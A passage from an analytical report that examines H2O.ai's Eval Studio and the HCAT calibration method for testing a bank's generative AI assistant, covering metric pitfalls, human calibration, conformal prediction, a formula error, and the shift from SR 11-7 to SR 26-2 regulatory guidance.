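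Technical failures also affect the averages. Since June 2025, every evaluator has assigned the worst value when the assistant doesn't return an answer. If 90 answers average 0.80 and ten calls time out, the overall average drops to 0.72, and the assistant fails even though none of its answers got worse. For toxicity, where the worst value is 1, a timed-out call counts as a maximally toxic answer. Counting failures is reasonable if customers would experience the same outages, but the bank should report them separately from answer quality.

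Missing scores can raise the average. Since May 2025, H2O.ai has let users ignore them up to a chosen percentage of the results. Suppose 95 answers average 0.76 and the evaluator produces no score for five difficult ones that should have scored 0.30 each. The application passes with a reported average of 0.76, but it would fail if all 100 answers were counted, because the average would be about 0.74.

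### Small changes to the prompt

An assistant should cope with customers' typing errors. To test this, Eval Studio can create altered copies of test prompts, a method H2O.ai calls perturbation. The alterations include randomly inserting or deleting characters, replacing characters with those on neighbouring keys, and adding errors typical of scanned text. Another type adds misleading information, but H2O.ai has left it out of the default list since December 2025 because it is slow and expensive.

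Many evaluators then report each case in which the score crossed the threshold after the change. With a threshold of 0.75, they report a fall from 0.76 to 0.74 but not one from 0.99 to 0.76. They also don't report answers that were wrong both before and after the typo. An assistant with few reported cases may therefore still be inaccurate, and the bank should also look at how far the scores moved.

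Some answers may cross the threshold for reasons other than the typo, because the assistant can answer differently the second time or the LLM judge can grade differently. As a control, H2O.ai provides a "copy" perturbation that repeats the prompt unchanged. If 6 of 100 answers cross the threshold after a typo and 5 of 100 cross it after a copy, the typos probably did little harm.

### Checks on agents

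Agents can create files and run programs as well as write answers. The agent sanity check looks mainly at the files. It tests whether they exist, aren't empty, and have the expected structure and field values, and it checks documents for empty pages. The main score is the share of files that pass, so an agent that produces eight files, two of them defective, scores 0.75. According to *Evaluators*, the check supports only H2O.ai's own agent system.

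H2O.ai expanded the check in September 2025. The *Change Log* lists eight metrics and three charts, which show how the agent's session went and how often its tools and scripts failed. These help a developer find a broken tool, but they don't establish whether the agent behaved acceptably. Suppose a bank employee asks an agent to waive a customer's fee and write a confirmation letter. If the agent waives the fee on the wrong account but writes a well-formed letter, every tool call may have succeeded and the file would pass.

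### Comparing two evaluations

In January 2026 H2O.ai added a comparison tool that can recommend one of two models if their evaluations share some questions and metrics. In February it added an overall summary to the library's comparison report and began listing the test cases by difference in rank, largest first.

The report highlights the number of comparable test cases, which the bank should check before reading the recommendation. If the bank tested its old model on 200 questions in March and a new one on 200 in June, but only 40 questions appear in both sets, the comparison covers only those 40. If the old model answered 29 of them correctly and the new one 32, the difference could easily be chance. Running both models on all 360 distinct questions would give the bank a much better basis for choosing.

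## Validating a system for use in a regulated business

Before a US bank uses a model, its validators normally check whether the design makes sense and whether the outputs match what happens in practice. H2O.ai built its MRM offering to extend these checks to generative systems, such as the policy assistant.

In its March 2025 announcement, *New Model Validation Capabilities Ensure Transparency, Compliance, and Trust in AI*, H2O.ai presents evaluation as a step that should come before deployment. Its chief executive, Sri Ambati, spoke of letting banks "confidently deploy" systems whose results they can audit and explain. In its course *Evaluating Generative AI Models with H2O Eval Studio* (2025), the company adds a commercial reason, which is that governance and reliability problems stop most AI projects from succeeding. H2O.ai claims to be first in the industry but offers no comparison with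 any other product.

### What the compliance labels mean

According to *Evaluators*, Eval Studio "conforms to" nine standards. Six come from NIST, the US standards agency, and concern safety, security, privacy, fairness, accountability and reliability. The other three come from SR 11-7, US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk. They are conceptual soundness (whether the design makes sense), outcomes analysis (whether outputs match actual outcomes) and ongoing monitoring. H2O.ai links its evaluators to these standards, and since July 2025 its library has had an "sr-11-7" category for test suites.

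H2O.ai assigned these labels itself and cites no outside body that checked them. They indicate what an evaluator is for, but they are not a certification. Software also cannot conform to SR 11-7 on a bank's behalf, because the guidance described what banks should do. For example, outcomes analysis of the policy assistant would include checking whether customers who repaid early paid a fee, but an evaluator only compares the assistant's reply with an expected answer. If the policy document is out of date, the assistant can get full marks while customers pay a fee that it told them did not exist.

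### Writing a test from the bank's documents

*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes HCAT, the method behind the MRM workflows. Three of the five authors worked at H2O.ai and two at Wells Fargo, an H2O.ai investor and customer.

HCAT starts from the documents the assistant searches. A program computes an embedding for each passage, reduces the embeddings' dimensions and groups similar passages into topics. It then samples passages from every topic, and an LLM writes questions about them. Some questions require only a single fact, while others require reasoning or information from several documents. H2O.ai's implementation, which the company documents in *Model Risk Management*, also generates expected answers. The bank can drop irrelevant topics and edit the questions before running the test.

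Sampling by topic keeps large subjects from crowding out small ones, but the bank still has to decide how many questions each topic needs. Suppose its documents contain 1,000 passages, 20 of them about early repayment. A sample of 100 passages in proportion to topic size would include two about early repayment. If the assistant gets 30% of questions on the topic wrong, it has a 49% chance of answering two questions correctly. Its chance of answering 20 correctly is below 0.1%. Sudjianto and colleagues also allow sampling by importance, which makes more sense for topics where a wrong answer costs customers money.

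A question written from one passage may lack context. The LLM might use the chapter on mortgages to write "Is there a fee for early repayment?" with the expected answer "Yes". An assistant that answered "No" from the chapter on personal loans would fail, although the question never mentioned mortgages. H2O.ai's validation step compares generated tests with their source text, but this test agrees with its source and would probably pass, so someone has to read the question to catch the ambiguity.

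A bank can also import its own "golden set" of test cases, using a workflow that H2O.ai added in January 2026, according to its *Release notes*. The bank could collect real questions from its call centre, have staff write the expected answers, and still use the tools for finding weak topics. This would also test the assistant on customers' own wording, which may differ more from the documents than an LLM's questions do.

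### The case against LLM judges

HCAT scores answers mainly with embeddings and natural language inference models. Sudjianto and colleagues consider it circular to have one LLM grade another, because the judge may share the misconceptions of the model it grades. They also expect banks to struggle to explain the grades to regulators, since nobody can fully inspect how the judge reached them. H2O.ai's documentation gives "LLMs cannot be trusted to evaluate LLMs" as a guiding principle.

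Neppalli and Malohlava, both co-authors of the paper, had announced EvalGPT 16 months earlier, with GPT-4 as its judge. The paper does not cite EvalGPT. Shared misconceptions would also distort a public leaderboard, though a leaderboard may need less justification than a bank's decision to release a system.

The objection about circularity also applies to tests that an LLM writes. If the LLM misreads a clause on notice periods, it will write a wrong expected answer, and an assistant built on the same model may make the same mistake and pass. This problem is easier to contain than an LLM judge's errors because staff can check 200 questions and answers once and reuse them, whereas a judge produces new verdicts in every run.

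Embeddings are only partly less opaque than LLM judges. A validator can see which two sentences produced a score and repeat the calculation. But the vectors come from a neural network, and the validator can't tell from the vectors why the network placed the two sentences close together. Sudjianto and colleagues do not test embeddings and LLM judges on the same answers, so they have not shown that embeddings make fewer mistakes.

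The product doesn't enforce the principle either. *Model Risk Management* advises customers to select evaluators by method, but *Evaluators* lists about a dozen that need an LLM judge. According to the *Change Log*, H2O.ai added support for Anthropic's Claude models in November 2025, both as judges and in its MRM tools. The company also suggests uploading the finished evaluation report to a RAG system, preferably its own, and asking how to reduce the risks, so an LLM would interpret the results of a method designed to avoid relying on LLMs' judgment.

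### From scores to human approval

HCAT estimates how likely a bank's staff would be to approve an answer, which a groundedness score such as 0.72 does not measure. It does this in two stages, each with its own sample of answers that people have labelled.

The first stage fits a curve to the labels. For approve-or-reject labels, Sudjianto and colleagues use logistic regression. Suppose the fit gives:

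probability of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(7 - 10 × score))

A score of 0.85 then corresponds to a 0.82 probability that staff would accept the answer, and a score of 0.72 to a probability of 0.55. At Eval Studio's usual threshold of 0.75, the probability is 0.62, so staff would reject nearly four in ten answers with that score.

The second stage, conformal prediction, identifies which answers need a person's attention. For each answer in the second sample, the program subtracts from 1 the probability that the curve gave to the reviewer's verdict. If the curve gave an answer a 90% chance of approval, the result is 0.1 if the reviewer approved it and 0.9 if the reviewer rejected it. High values mean the curve was badly wrong. For 90% confidence with 99 labelled answers, the cutoff is the 90th smallest of these values.

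Suppose the cutoff is 0.7. For each new answer, the program keeps every verdict with a probability of at least 1 - 0.7 = 0.3:

| Score | Probability of approval | Probability of rejection | Verdicts kept | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.18 | Approve | The answer passes |
| 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Approve and reject | A person reviews it |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.82 | Reject | The answer fails |

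With this curve, a person reviews answers that score between about 0.62 and 0.78. If the cutoff is below 0.5, some answers end up with neither verdict and also need review.

The 90% means that the verdicts kept will include the reviewer's own at least 90% of the time, averaged over all answers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers keep both verdicts. The program can't be wrong about these, because the reviewer must choose one of the two. All 100 permitted errors could therefore fall among the 600 answers that the program decides alone, an error rate of 17%. Sudjianto and colleagues write that a single verdict indicates high confidence, but a bank should separately measure the error rate for answers with a single verdict.

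H2O.ai's announcement mentions conformal prediction, but *Model Risk Management* describes a simpler procedure. A reviewer looks at small samples of answers and agrees or disagrees with each pass or fail verdict, and the metric's threshold changes accordingly. H2O.ai advises users to keep resampling until they are satisfied with the results and the thresholds. This lets a team eager to release its assistant stop at a convenient threshold. A bank could guard against that by fixing the threshold and then labelling another 100 answers that were not used to choose it.

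The reviewers may also disagree with each other. Since January 2026, Eval Studio has recorded reviewers' decisions and comments on test cases and let users export them. If two people label the same answers and each approves 80%, chance alone would produce 68% agreement. If they actually agree on 90%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 - 0.68) / (1 - 0.68), or about 0.69. A much lower value would suggest that the bank needs to give its reviewers clearer instructions before it calibrates anything to their labels.

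### When the labels go out of date

Conformal prediction assumes that the labelled answers and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. This holds if the bank draws its labelled sample at random from the same stream of answers that it later scores.

The assumption can fail on the first day if the bank calibrates on questions written by an LLM and then applies the result to customers' questions. It can also fail if reviewers label only the answers that look doubtful. Later, a new model, a rewritten policy or a new product can make the old labels a poor guide.

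H2O.ai's February 2026 question-drift evaluator can detect some of these changes. Its formula uses the average embedding of each period's questions:

drift = 1 - cosine similarity (earlier average, newer average)

Suppose all of last quarter's questions had the vector (1, 0), and a tenth of this quarter's are about a new product with the vector (0, 1). The average moves to (0.9, 0.1), a drift of only about 0.006. A bank that waited for a large value would miss the new product. Counting the new questions that are far from every topic it has tested would work better. A new model or a rewritten policy would not change the drift if customers kept asking the same questions.

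### Finding and repairing weak topics

HCAT breaks results down by topic, question type and combinations of the two. For instance, the assistant might answer simple questions about mortgages well but fail when it has to combine two clauses.

Results for these combinations are hard to interpret because each combination has few questions. With 20 topics and ten types of question there are 200 combinations, so a test of 400 questions has two for each. If the assistant's true failure rate is 20% in every combination, it will fail both questions in about 4% of them, or eight combinations. The chart would show these eight as weaknesses, although the difference is due to chance. The bank should write new questions for them and see whether the failures persist.

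Eval Studio also groups failed tests that resemble each other. H2O.ai says the grouping algorithm typically misses the underlying cause, so a specialist has to read each group and work out what the failures have in common.

One of H2O.ai's repairs can interfere with later tests. Eval Studio can compile difficult questions and their answers into a document called a "corpus patch", which the bank can add to the collection that the assistant searches. If the bank then repeats the same test, the assistant can look up the answers, and its score will rise even if it handles other questions on the topic no better than before. The bank therefore needs new questions to find out whether the patch helped. It should also check every answer in the patch, because the patch can include replies that failed a metric but that a reviewer approved. If the reviewer was wrong, the error becomes part of the source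 documents, and the assistant will score well on groundedness whenever it repeats the error.

Eval Studio can also use the calibrated thresholds after release. Its guardrails service scores replies before they reach the customer and can block those that fail a threshold. A badly chosen threshold would block good answers or let bad ones through.

### How much evidence supports HCAT

Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the calibration with groundedness scores and human labels, but their text and captions don't report how many answers people labelled or how often the calibrated scores matched the labels. They list the size and diversity of the human sample as a limitation. The paper explains how to calibrate scores but provides no evidence that the calibrated scores predict human judgment well.

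Norman and colleagues measured LLM judges' agreement with people and corrected it for chance. HCAT has no comparable figure, so a bank can't tell from the published evidence whether embeddings or judges would agree more closely with its own staff. It could find out by having staff label 200 answers and calculating kappa for each method against their labels.

One of HCAT's formulas also has a significant error. To measure whether an answer covers everything in the retrieved context, Sudjianto and colleagues propose the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total change needed to turn one set of sentences into the other. A lower distance is better, and two identical texts should have a distance of 0. To simplify the calculation, they replace the minimum with the average distance over all pairs of sentences, which is above 0 even for identical texts if their sentences differ from one another.

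Suppose the context has two sentences that are 0.8 apart and the answer repeats both exactly. Each sentence is at distance 0 from its copy and 0.8 from the other sentence, so the shortcut gives (0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0) / 4 = 0.4. An answer that repeats only one of the two also scores (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4, even though it leaves out half the content. With cosine distance, a vague sentence whose embedding lies midway between the two would score about 0.23, better than the exact copy.

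Even a correct calculation would not suit every question. If a customer asks only about the fee and the retrieved passage also covers notice periods and payment methods, a good short reply will look incomplete. With the paper's other measure of completeness, a bank can give irrelevant sentences less weight, but it needs a way to decide which ones are irrelevant.

### After SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

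This undermines the compliance argument for Eval Studio. Its SR 11-7 labels refer to guidance that is no longer in force, and renaming them wouldn't help, because the new guidance, SR 26-2, doesn't cover the systems that Eval Studio mainly tests. The agencies also state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

SR 26-2 may cover the scoring method even though it does not cover the assistant. The guidance applies to complex quantitative methods that use statistical theory to turn data into estimates, including AI that is neither generative nor agentic. An embedding metric with a calibration curve arguably fits this definition. The agencies also describe validating vendors' products as an important part of managing model risk, even when the vendor keeps its code or data secret. A bank that relies on Eval Studio may therefore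 have reason to validate Eval Studio itself.

Banks must still control the risks of a generative assistant. Under SR 26-2, banks choose suitable controls for tools that it doesn't cover, and supervisors can still act when poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. Stanley (2026) makes the same point about banks' responsibilities in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*.

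The older ideas are still a useful way to organise this work. SR 26-2 keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and "effective challenge", or criticism from experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. A good Eval Studio report does not amount to effective challenge if the team that built the assistant also chose the tests, labelled the answers and set the thresholds.

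H2O.ai's documentation was slow to reflect the change, though the record covers only the first weeks after it. *Evaluators* still cited SR 11-7 on 22 April, five days after its replacement. As of 18 May, the latest *Change Log* entry was still the one from February, which states that the drift evaluator "Supports SR 11-7 ongoing monitoring requirements". The November release notes for H2O.ai's hosted platform do not mention a label change either.

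Regulators are still examining how banks use AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, announced the agencies' plans to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

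On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examining banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the term it now uses for AI. The framework, which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this logic, the policy assistant would need more testing if the bank also let it waive fees.

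The framework does not create a new standard that H2O.ai could advertise meeting. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. But examiners may ask whether a bank's monitoring covers rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank that had only the averages on Eval Studio's leaderboard could tell examiners little about those events.

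Vendors may also face closer scrutiny. The agencies have proposed new guidance on third-party risk and on 13 November gave the public more time to comment, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).
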